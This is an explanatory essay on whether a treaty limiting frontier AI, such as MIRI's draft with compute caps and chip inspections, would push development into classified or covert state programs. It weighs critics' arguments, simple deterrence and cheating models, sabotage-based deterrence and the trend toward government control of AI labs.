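# Whether International Limits on AI Would Push Frontier Development into Secret Government Programs

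## What an AI agreement would restrict, and what makes a program secret

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some researchers fear that humans could lose control of such systems, and they have proposed that states agree to limit their development. One objection is that limits would stop only the visible work, because a government that thinks AI is decisive for its security would continue in a secret military or intelligence program. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026, so what states would do under one has to be inferred from their incentives, the history of arms control and their present AI policies.

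### How developers build frontier AI

A current AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that can run to hundreds of billions or trillions. An automated process called training gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips working together in data centers, which are buildings with a heavy supply of electricity and cooling. After training, the developer can run the model (called inference) on far fewer chips, or copy the weights to another site like any other file.

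Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Few people make such advances. The paper puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000 and reports a common belief that a few hundred of them matter most.

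Proposals for a treaty usually set their limits by compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute can be counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Compute also depends on physical goods from a narrow supply chain. As of 2025, the American company Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine essential to producing them. The supply chain is somewhat more complicated than this because China has its own chip industry.

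Compute is an imperfect measure of capability because algorithms keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow models that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the treaty took effect. A fixed cap therefore limits capability less over time unless the treaty also slows research.

### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead because most frontier development happens there, and other states would join them. The two powers would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules, and either power could veto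 its decisions.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website of the 2025 book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training thresholds as the MIRI draft but a different governing body. Its council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of the council could order an inspection of a suspected site, whereas under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could block one, including one on its own soil.

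The MIRI draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²² FLOP but under the prohibitions | Developer's state reports it beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing; only methods on an approved list |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval |

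These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap. By the authors' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so no treaty could recall those weights. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving the models much. The Technical Body could license larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

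To enforce the thresholds, states would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the state has declared to the Technical Body. The limit of 16 is based on how long training would take. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a training run uses perhaps half of that in practice, so 16 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. At that rate, they would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would take two years to reach the prohibited range at 10²⁴, which makes prohibited training impractical. About 400 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

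The draft would give states 120 days to gather their clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, with serial numbers where available. States would then update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the chips in use, possibly with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work, and would track new chips from the factory to the data center. Companies could keep ownership of their data centers, subject to this monitoring.

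The limits on research cover four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to build
- ways of spreading training over many sites, or of otherwise evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body would classify each activity as "controlled" or "banned." Researchers could pursue controlled activities under monitoring, but they could not pursue banned ones or publish work on them, and this ban on publication would itself create secrets. Officials would interview researchers and track where they work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted. Scher and colleagues rely on detection and penalties to counter cheating. The penalties range from sanctions to military strikes on data centers.

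One premise of the draft agreement may no longer hold. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence merely by being run, so monitoring could concentrate on training. On 30 November 2026, after talks with AI companies and the country's AI Security Institute, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If so, an agreement negotiated today would have to cover what models do as well as how developers train them, and Scher and colleagues expect monitoring what models do to be harder and more intrusive.

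### Classified, exempt and covert programs

The word "secret" covers three situations that differ in law.

A **classified program** is government work whose content, and sometimes existence, may legally be known only to people with security clearance. A program can be classified without breaking any treaty. START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear arsenals, included a classified agreement to exchange the locations of their strategic arms. The two governments shared this information with each other but kept it from the public. Under the MIRI draft, an intelligence agency could likewise run an existing model on secret material in a data center that its government had declared.

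An **exempt program** is work that a treaty leaves outside its limits. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground without violating the treaty. Exempt work may be public or classified, but in both cases the treaty gives the other parties no right to inspect it.

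A **covert program** is work that a state hides from the other parties to a treaty because the treaty forbids it. North Korea's undeclared plutonium production is a nuclear example. In AI, the clearest example would be a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in an undeclared facility, meaning one that the state was required to report to inspectors but did not.

A classified program is kept secret from the public, but foreign inspectors may still know a good deal about it. A covert program has to deceive those inspectors and foreign intelligence services. A classified program can also become covert. A classified data center that a government had properly declared would become the site of a covert program as soon as its operators began a prohibited run there, and nobody outside the site would see a difference.

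### Two kinds of agreement

The scope for lawful secrecy under a treaty depends mainly on whether the treaty covers the armed forces. A **comprehensive agreement** limits all frontier development, whoever does it, while a **civilian-only agreement** limits companies and universities but not military work.

The MIRI draft is comprehensive and includes military and intelligence data centers above the 16-chip line, though they would face lighter inspection, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues offer this as a concession to make the treaty acceptable, and they admit that uneven inspection could look unfair. They also name military facilities as places where states may be unable to gather intelligence on their rivals, so the sites with the lightest inspection would be among the hardest to check by other means.

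Under a civilian-only agreement, a government could legally exempt a project from the limits by moving it from a company to its defense ministry. Under a comprehensive agreement, the limits would still apply after the move, and the government would have to break the treaty to exceed them. Past cheating on arms treaties is therefore evidence mainly about comprehensive agreements. For civilian-only agreements, it matters more how readily governments can absorb private AI work. The boundary between civilian and military work would be hard to police, because both use the same chips and often the same models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

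### Diplomacy in December 2026

Governments are still far from either kind of agreement. No treaty sets binding limits on frontier AI, and Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for theirs did not exist. The closest thing to a joint commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Its signatories promise common methods of evaluation and warnings about serious incidents, and the developers among them promise to be able to shut their models down, even during training, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, counts six and ten. Neither list includes the United States or China, although the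 American treasury secretary joined the discussions. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but does not mention a cap on compute. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. On 23 November Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

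### Four routes into secrecy

If states agreed on limits, frontier work could move into secret government programs in several ways. A government could nationalize an AI company by taking ownership of it or its assets, or it could increase its control while the company stays in private hands, which is called soft nationalization. A private laboratory could continue the work under classified contracts with a defense or intelligence agency. A state could fund and direct a single large national project, often compared to the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Or officials could leave the researchers where they are and keep their findings and models from the public through security classification, which legally restricts information whose release could harm national security.

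## The case that restrictions would drive frontier AI into secrecy

Critics of AI treaties expect governments to sign limits and then use routes like these to get around them. Their full argument has three steps:

1. Governments will still want frontier AI after they sign.
2. Hiding the work will cost them less than giving it up.
3. The hidden work will be worse for the world than open work.

Few critics defend all three steps. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, comes closest. It argues for each step, although its point about the dangers of hidden work concerns only private labs, not state programs. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that states would cheat and resist inspection, but it does not claim that hidden work is worse. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), by the Internet Governance Project,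 a research group on internet policy, takes much the same position.

### Why governments would still want frontier AI

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. Six months later, Belrose argued that any country would gain enormous economic and military benefits by refusing to sign an agreement, or by signing it "while covertly continuing AI research." She considers the race to build the atomic bomb a better precedent than the ban on chemical weapons, because she expects autonomous weapons to give a far larger military advantage than chemical weapons ever did.

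McBride and Thierer, who work on technology policy at the Oxford Internet Institute and the R Street Institute, compare AI safety treaties to idealistic Cold War thinking about earlier technologies. They write that states sign such agreements, but "when a nation's security or prosperity is threatened, they cheat." They give no example of a treaty that a state broke. They conclude that the United States should accept no binding limits, because its rivals would use the time to catch up.

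A more formal version of the argument is that racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) rejects this argument and traces it to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). It also quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." The institute meant a moratorium by the United States alone, so its warning has little bearing on a treaty that binds both countries.

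Recent statements from the American and Chinese governments fit the critics' prediction. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in frontier development, first in the United States and then worldwide. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, President Trump refused because he wanted to keep the American lead over China, and said "whoever wins AI, wins." China's foreign ministry called the proposal fearmongering. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing.

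These statements are good evidence that both governments value frontier AI, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a treaty. Neither government was reacting to an offer that combined equal limits with inspections. Trump was objecting to a slowdown that he thought would let China catch up. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to distrust the essay. Su argued that China would not accept a pause shaped by American companies.

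### Why hiding the work might cost less than stopping it

McBride and Thierer think inspectors would have trouble detecting violations. Nuclear and chemical weapons can be monitored because they often need parts that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. They concede that frontier AI also takes vast resources today, but expect this to change quickly. Even if only a handful of countries could build such systems, inspectors would need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, and McBride and Thierer think governments are highly unlikely to allow it.

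This objection is weaker against a treaty that limits chips, because an inspector can count chips without reading any code. It does apply to parts of the MIRI draft, which would have American and Chinese inspectors approve the training methods used in medium-sized runs.

In a passage first published in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*, IGP argues that every state and company would have "a strong incentive to defect from a moratorium." Reliable detection would not solve the problem, in its view, because the complying governments could not enforce the agreement against a government "of sufficient size and power." The clearest examples are the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI treaty.

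Belrose adds that cheating would become easier with time. Computing power per dollar of graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a given budget buys 16 times as much after ten years, so a secret project would need less money and space. Most of the proposals she criticized restricted software but not chip research. The MIRI draft restricts both, which would slow this trend if states complied. Even so, Scher and colleagues list covert projects backed by member states among the ways their own treaty could fail.

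### Why hidden work might be worse than open work

Belrose predicts that a pause would produce illegal AI labs, which would rent computing power in countries outside the agreement and presumably care less about safety than legal labs do. The least cautious researchers would also take jobs with foreign labs, many of them remotely. She assumes here that the pause covers only some countries. Her underground labs are private groups evading their own governments, so her prediction does not automatically apply to a covert program that a government runs and funds.

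Her view of safety research suggests how the argument might extend to state programs. She thinks researchers make AI safer by testing a current model, correcting what goes wrong and testing again. Under a pause, outside researchers would have only older models to test. If a government secretly built a stronger one, a small group with security clearance would do all the testing, and nobody else could notice what they had missed.

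IGP warns about the militarization of AI, but it blames AI companies, rather than a treaty, for encouraging Washington to see the technology as a weapon against China. The most direct claims about military secrecy come from comments on internet forums. One commenter guesses that if private companies paused, defense projects would become the frontier in about three years, and that safety research would then be much harder. The commenter gives no evidence for either prediction. The claim that hidden work is worse is therefore the least developed part of the critics' case, although they need it to show that a treaty would do harm and not merely fail.

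### The incentive to cheat, in numbers

A small model shows how the desire for AI, the chance of detection and the penalty combine. Suppose a government is choosing between complying with a comprehensive agreement and starting a covert program. Set the value of complying at zero. Let G be the gain if the program succeeds unseen, L the loss if others catch it first, and p the chance that they do. On average, cheating is worth

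(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is above zero when p is smaller than G/(G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 0.25. With a 20 percent chance of being caught, the government expects to gain 8 and lose 6, so it does better to cheat. With a 30 percent chance, it expects to gain 7 and lose 9, so it does better to comply. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratio of G to L affects the threshold.

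| Situation | G | L | Cheating pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government trusts its rival to comply | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| It fears that its rival is cheating | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| It has the same fear and expects the agreement to collapse | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| The treaty exempts military work | 10 | 0 | 100% |

Fear that a rival is cheating raises G, because a government that complies while its rival cheats falls behind, which makes a program of its own more valuable. The same fear may also lower L, since there is less to lose from wrecking an agreement that the other side is already breaking. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable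 brakes. Without such assurance, two governments that both prefer the agreement could each break it out of suspicion.

If an agreement exempts military work, that work is legal, and a government faces no penalty if it is discovered. The risk of detection therefore doesn't deter the government, which is why the critics' case is strongest against agreements that restrict only civilian development.

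The economist Li Gan has worked out a fuller version of this model. In Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries agree to pause, share the burden of monitoring, and can each secretly resume. The payoffs are:

- 2.5 for each country if both comply
- 3.2 for a country that cheats and gets away with it
- 1.0 for a country that others catch in time, because its rival restarts and the race resumes
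- 0.6 for a country that complies while its rival gets away with cheating

Relative to complying, the gain from cheating is 0.7 and the loss from being caught is 1.5, so the threshold is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so 32 percent is not an estimate of what would deter a real government. The game is more useful for showing that the loss from being caught can be large without any sanctions. The cheat loses only the benefits of the pause, but those include a lower risk of catastrophe. Even if IGP is right that nobody can punish a great power, the great power could still have something to lose.

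Gan's payoffs also show how strongly a government can suspect its rival of cheating and still do better by complying. If each country has a 40 percent chance of catching the other, a government that is sure its rival is complying expects a payoff of 2.5 from complying and 2.32 from cheating. It therefore complies. But if it thinks there is more than about a 43 percent chance that its rival is cheating, cheating becomes the better choice.

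The agreement also becomes harder to enforce over time. Detection helps only if it comes early enough for the other country to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind starts six months back and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later can move faster. It would need 8.6 months if it started after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring that has a 32 percent chance of catching the program in time at the start would have only about a 17 percent chance after two years, and cheating would then be worthwhile. If the country that is behind had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

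These figures assume that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. A treaty that also limited chip production would slow the process. Gan also counts a cheat as successful once it overtakes the paused leader, even though the leader in this example would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. If only finishing first matters, the weaker country gains much less from secret work.

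### What the simple model leaves out

The most important omission is the possibility that a leader believes the technology itself is dangerous. G includes only the benefits of success. If a leader sees a 15 percent chance that a successful secret program ends in catastrophe, and counts catastrophe as a loss of 50, G falls from 10 to 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1. With L still at 30, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about 3 percent. If the leader counts catastrophe as a loss of 57 or more, cheating is not worthwhile even when detection is impossible.

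Roussel and colleagues build a game around this belief. Two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The paper's formulas give thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest where superintelligence can almost certainly be built. Each state would match a rival's pause if it judged losing control of AI to be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It would pause while its rival raced only if it judged losing control to be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each needs to believe that the other will stop. The game has no inspectors and no option to cheat in secret, so it bears on whether governments would still want the technology but not on whether they could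 hide it.

Much of the disagreement about secrecy stems from different beliefs about how dangerous AI is. The critics tend to think the danger is smaller than treaty advocates do. McBride and Thierer think several common fears are overblown, and IGP disputes the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful AI. Belrose concedes that a pause might be in every country's interest if pessimists about AI safety were right, but doubts that anyone could persuade every government of it. Roussel and colleagues reply that official concern is growing, and cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But signing it required very little of those countries, so Trump's refusal to slow down is better evidence of how willing they are to give up an advantage.

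The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own game, and note that a party trying to win the next American presidential election may favor policies that harm the country in the long term. A government may also fail to control its own agencies. One blog commenter worries most about an American military or intelligence agency secretly continuing the work. Such an agency would get much of the benefit if the work succeeded, while the whole country would bear the loss if other states found out, so the agency might cheat when the president would not.

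Finally, leaders have to guess p, the chance of being caught. Suppose G is 10, L is 30 and p is 40 percent, but a leader's advisers estimate it at 20 percent. The leader goes ahead, expecting to gain 2 on average, when the program's true expected value is −6. A treaty can therefore fail to prevent cheating even if its inspectors are good enough to make cheating a mistake. A leader who judges by known cases could also overestimate p and comply, because governments hear about the secret programs that others exposed and may never hear about the ones that stayed hidden.

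## Two replies: cheating can be deterred, and secrecy is growing without a treaty

Supporters of an AI treaty can answer the critics in two ways. First, MIRI argues that leaders frightened enough to halt AI development would also insist on strict inspections and punish anyone who cheated. Second, competition is already bringing AI companies closer to governments, and much of the secrecy that critics expect from a treaty would therefore develop without one.

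### MIRI's plan for catching and stopping cheats

In a post written after its draft treaty, MIRI responds to readers who expect China to sign and then start a covert project. It divides the problem into verification and enforcement. Verification gives each government good reason to believe the others are keeping the rules. Enforcement prevents or punishes breaches, which should deter governments from attempting them.

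MIRI is more confident about verifying chips than research, though it expects inspectors to miss some chips. It admits that it has no working definition of what research to ban and no settled way to check compliance. One of its ideas is to place American and Chinese auditors inside companies such as OpenAI, which would keep selling products built on existing models. One precedent is American nuclear plants, each of which has two government inspectors on site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) has since listed 28 possible verification methods, some for finding covert projects. It ranks them by an informal judgment of costs and benefits, so they are still only candidates for testing.

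On enforcement, MIRI uses a distinction from deterrence theory. **Deterrence by denial** means threatening to make the forbidden project fail, for example by wrecking its chips, while **deterrence by punishment** means threatening to leave the government worse off even if the project succeeds, for example through sanctions.

Denial has to be very reliable if it is the only threat, because a government that loses a secret project loses little more than the money it spent. Suppose the program in the earlier example, which is worth 10 if it succeeds, costs 2 to run. If other states can only shut it down, cheating is worth (1 − p) × 10 − 2 on average, where p is the chance that they find it and stop it in time. Cheating is then worthwhile until p reaches 80 percent. If they also impose a penalty of 30 whenever they stop it, that threshold falls to 20 percent.

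The MIRI draft would use both kinds of threat. In a companion post about countries that refuse to join, MIRI describes steps that would also apply to members: sanctions, then cyberattacks on the project, then seizing or disabling its hardware. Member states could call for an inspection of a suspected site within 24 hours. A country that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralize its chip clusters, and it would remain a target if it then raced for superintelligence.

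MIRI's precedents are North Korea and Iran. North Korea left the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, and most of the world responded with severe sanctions. Foreign powers have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. Neither case is strong evidence about enforcing limits on the United States or China, which could use nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack. The draft treaty's Executive Council would also decide by consensus, so if one of the two countries broke the treaty, the other would probably have to respond without the council's backing.

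MIRI thinks leaders would act anyway. If they believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, they would see a hidden project as a threat to their countries' survival. They would spend billions on better inspections and resort to what MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint," telling other governments to prove their compliance or lose their data centers.

### The political will MIRI assumes

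This argument depends on political will that the critics think is missing. MIRI accepts that today's governments lack that will, but claims that if leaders came to share even part of MIRI's fear, they would accept invasive checks, and the checks would work. On this view, a government that still wanted superintelligence badly enough to build it in secret would not have signed a halt.

That is a good reply to the worry that today's governments would sign the MIRI draft and then cheat. It is weaker if a government signs for some other reason, such as slowing a rival or satisfying worried voters. The fear would also have to last. MIRI thinks a halt might need to run for decades, so leaders who had not negotiated it, and might not believe the danger was real, would have to enforce it.

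President Trump has shown little of this fear. On 26 September 2026 he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and likened warnings about AI to other "hoaxes," in which he includes climate change. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes him rejecting cooperation with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he repeated the refusal within a week, when he announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

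President Trump has still been willing to talk. In late September he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The channel, officially called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After another meeting in November, the American treasury secretary said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these steps puts a binding limit on how powerful a model anyone may build. The two governments are willing to discuss particular dangers, but they are not nearly as alarmed as MIRI's plan requires.

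Shared fear might not be enough either, because it helps the treaty only as long as leaders also trust the inspections. Fear makes a secret program less attractive, but leaders who suspect that a rival has a hidden project that nobody can stop may decide it is safer to build superintelligence first. MIRI warns that governments in this position might abandon the treaty and join the race. Scher and colleagues likewise think leaders may end up weighing the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

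One suggestion for building that trust would itself create a secret program. Some readers told MIRI that after a halt nobody would know what a covert project could achieve. International authorities might therefore run a closely supervised "shadow" project, using only as many chips as they thought a cheater could hide. MIRI has not decided whether this is sensible testing or a way of causing the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent. The shadow project would be exempt from the halt, and officials would presumably classify its results because they could help cheaters.

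### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also deter each other without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that had superintelligence to itself could dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and if those failed, they could escalate to missile strikes on data centers or a wider conflict. A government that expected this would not make the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which each nuclear power would retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM rivals strike before the project succeeds. The main trigger for sabotage would be AI systems doing AI research without human help.

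MAIM works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that spies who watch chips and data centers could miss an advance in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 with R1, a model developed for much less than American frontier models cost. Spies would also have to watch many labs, and a breakthrough could come too fast for a rival to respond. A government might miss a breakthrough and act too late, or it might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason.

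Arnold also expects the threat of sabotage to make governments more secretive. Each side would guard its work closely, hunt for spies and perhaps spread false information to make its progress look slower. Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that if the United States expected China to attack and did not want to fight over it, its best strategy might be not to race visibly. MAIM could then produce the same hidden programs that critics expect from a treaty. To avoid this, governments would have to leave their projects partly exposed on purpose. Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other private groups but weak enough for rival states to see progress and sabotage it.

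David Abecassis of MIRI considers the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would force rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections, a government would not know when a rival had done something that justified sabotage. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, sabotage slowed the American and Chinese projects but never halted them. He would rather set limits earlier, on making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers, because outsiders can check those activities more easily. The MIRI draft's inspections focus on the same two activities.

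Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money a competitor can't spare. They also expect deterrence to lead to cooperation, because governments would probably prefer some visibility into each other's projects, and some leverage over them, to an all-out race. The more stable versions of MAIM they describe include verification and enforcement, which makes those versions similar to a treaty.

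Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that sabotage slows American AI development by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying three guesses: a 70 percent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it then attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. Even then, Delaney thinks, whether some country tried a secret breakout would depend largely on verification. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and assurance.

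### How state control grows without a treaty

MAIM could increase secrecy even without a treaty. More ordinarily, secrecy could grow because governments take a closer interest in any technology that affects their security. Barnett and Scher expect this to happen with AI and do not think light regulation can last. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that large secret state AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood how superintelligence could increase their power.

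A June 2026 article, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, sets out how American control would probably grow:

1. **Visibility.** Companies report on their models, their large computing clusters and any serious incidents, and officials test the models.
2. **Conditional permission.** The government gains a say over some training runs and releases, and can restrict who uses a model or whether a company publishes its weights.
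3. **Operational integration.** Companies develop some models in classified programs, depend on defense and intelligence contracts, and give the government priority in a crisis.
4. **Takeover.** The government takes formal control of a company, either because the other measures have failed or because of a crisis.

The article places the United States early in this sequence. Companies already voluntarily let officials test some models, and an executive order that month offered them classified testing before release. The article predicts that the big labs will end up much like defense contractors, privately owned but tied closely to the state. China already has more ways to steer its companies, so it has less need to seize them.

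State control can increase without increasing secrecy. A reporting rule, for example, gives officials more information without reducing what the public learns. Operational integration would increase secrecy, because frontier development itself would then be restricted to people with security clearances. This could happen without a change in the company's ownership, so someone watching only for nationalization would miss it.

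The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further along:

- a model with dangerous new abilities, for example in hacking or biology
- a major training run or advance that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

Each government's precautions can also alarm the other. Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's principles limit military uses. American analysts often assume that Chinese labs are effectively part of the state. The Cairo Review considers both readings incomplete, but even without a treaty, each gives a government a reason to tighten control of its own labs, and the other government then takes that as confirmation of its suspicions.

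### What a treaty would add or remove

A well-verified halt would make three of those four events less likely. Companies would not build more dangerous models, inspectors would know about large training runs in advance, and a sudden Chinese breakthrough would be harder to achieve. Military dependence would remain, because armed forces could keep using the models they already had.

An agreement might also prevent some of the misreading. The Cairo Review argues that a framework including China would let the two governments discuss dangerous models, testing and emergencies before their security agencies concluded that only state control was safe. This is the best argument that an agreement would reduce secrecy, but it supports talks, warnings and incident reports, and the Cairo Review expects the race to continue largely unchanged. A cap on training would demand far more of both governments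 and give them something to hide, so a halt would not necessarily bring the same benefits as talks.

A treaty would also add secrecy. The MIRI draft bans the publication of some research, and a shadow project, if international authorities ever ran one, would probably be secret too. The larger change would be in the frontier work that continued despite the treaty. A company can now announce that it is training a powerful model, but under a comprehensive halt, anyone still training one would have to hide it from inspectors and foreign spies as well as the public. There might be much less secret work in total, with the remainder much better hidden. An agreement that covered only civilian work would instead give governments a legal reason to move frontier projects into the military.

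In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons that often frames this choice is steering American policy off course. Her examples are a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI and the energy secretary's description of the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2." She grants that the comparison helps in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that affects millions of people. But a nuclear weapon does its harm when someone launches it, while a released model does harm later, through the many people who use it. She wants the government to have time to deal with these threats.

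If Gibbons is right, some of the pressure for secrecy comes from a poor analogy with the Manhattan Project. That project was secret, and officials who copy it are likely to copy the secrecy too. The Cairo Review also warns that Beijing may take American talk of atomic bombs as a statement of Washington's intentions. But treaty supporters use nuclear comparisons as well, and many of their proposals borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors. This is a particular problem for MIRI, because its plan depends on convincing leaders that AI could kill everyone, and in the Cairo Review's view such talk strengthens the case for state control of the labs. A president convinced of the danger might ask for a treaty or for a secret national project.

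### Separating the two causes

No treaty is in force, so today's classified AI work cannot be the result of one, and its growth provides a baseline for judging any future agreement. Suppose that 10 percent of a country's frontier researchers work in classified programs when a treaty takes effect, and that the share has been rising by 4 percentage points a year. If the share reaches 30 percent two years later, the earlier trend would account for 8 of the 20 added points, and the treaty for at most the other 12.

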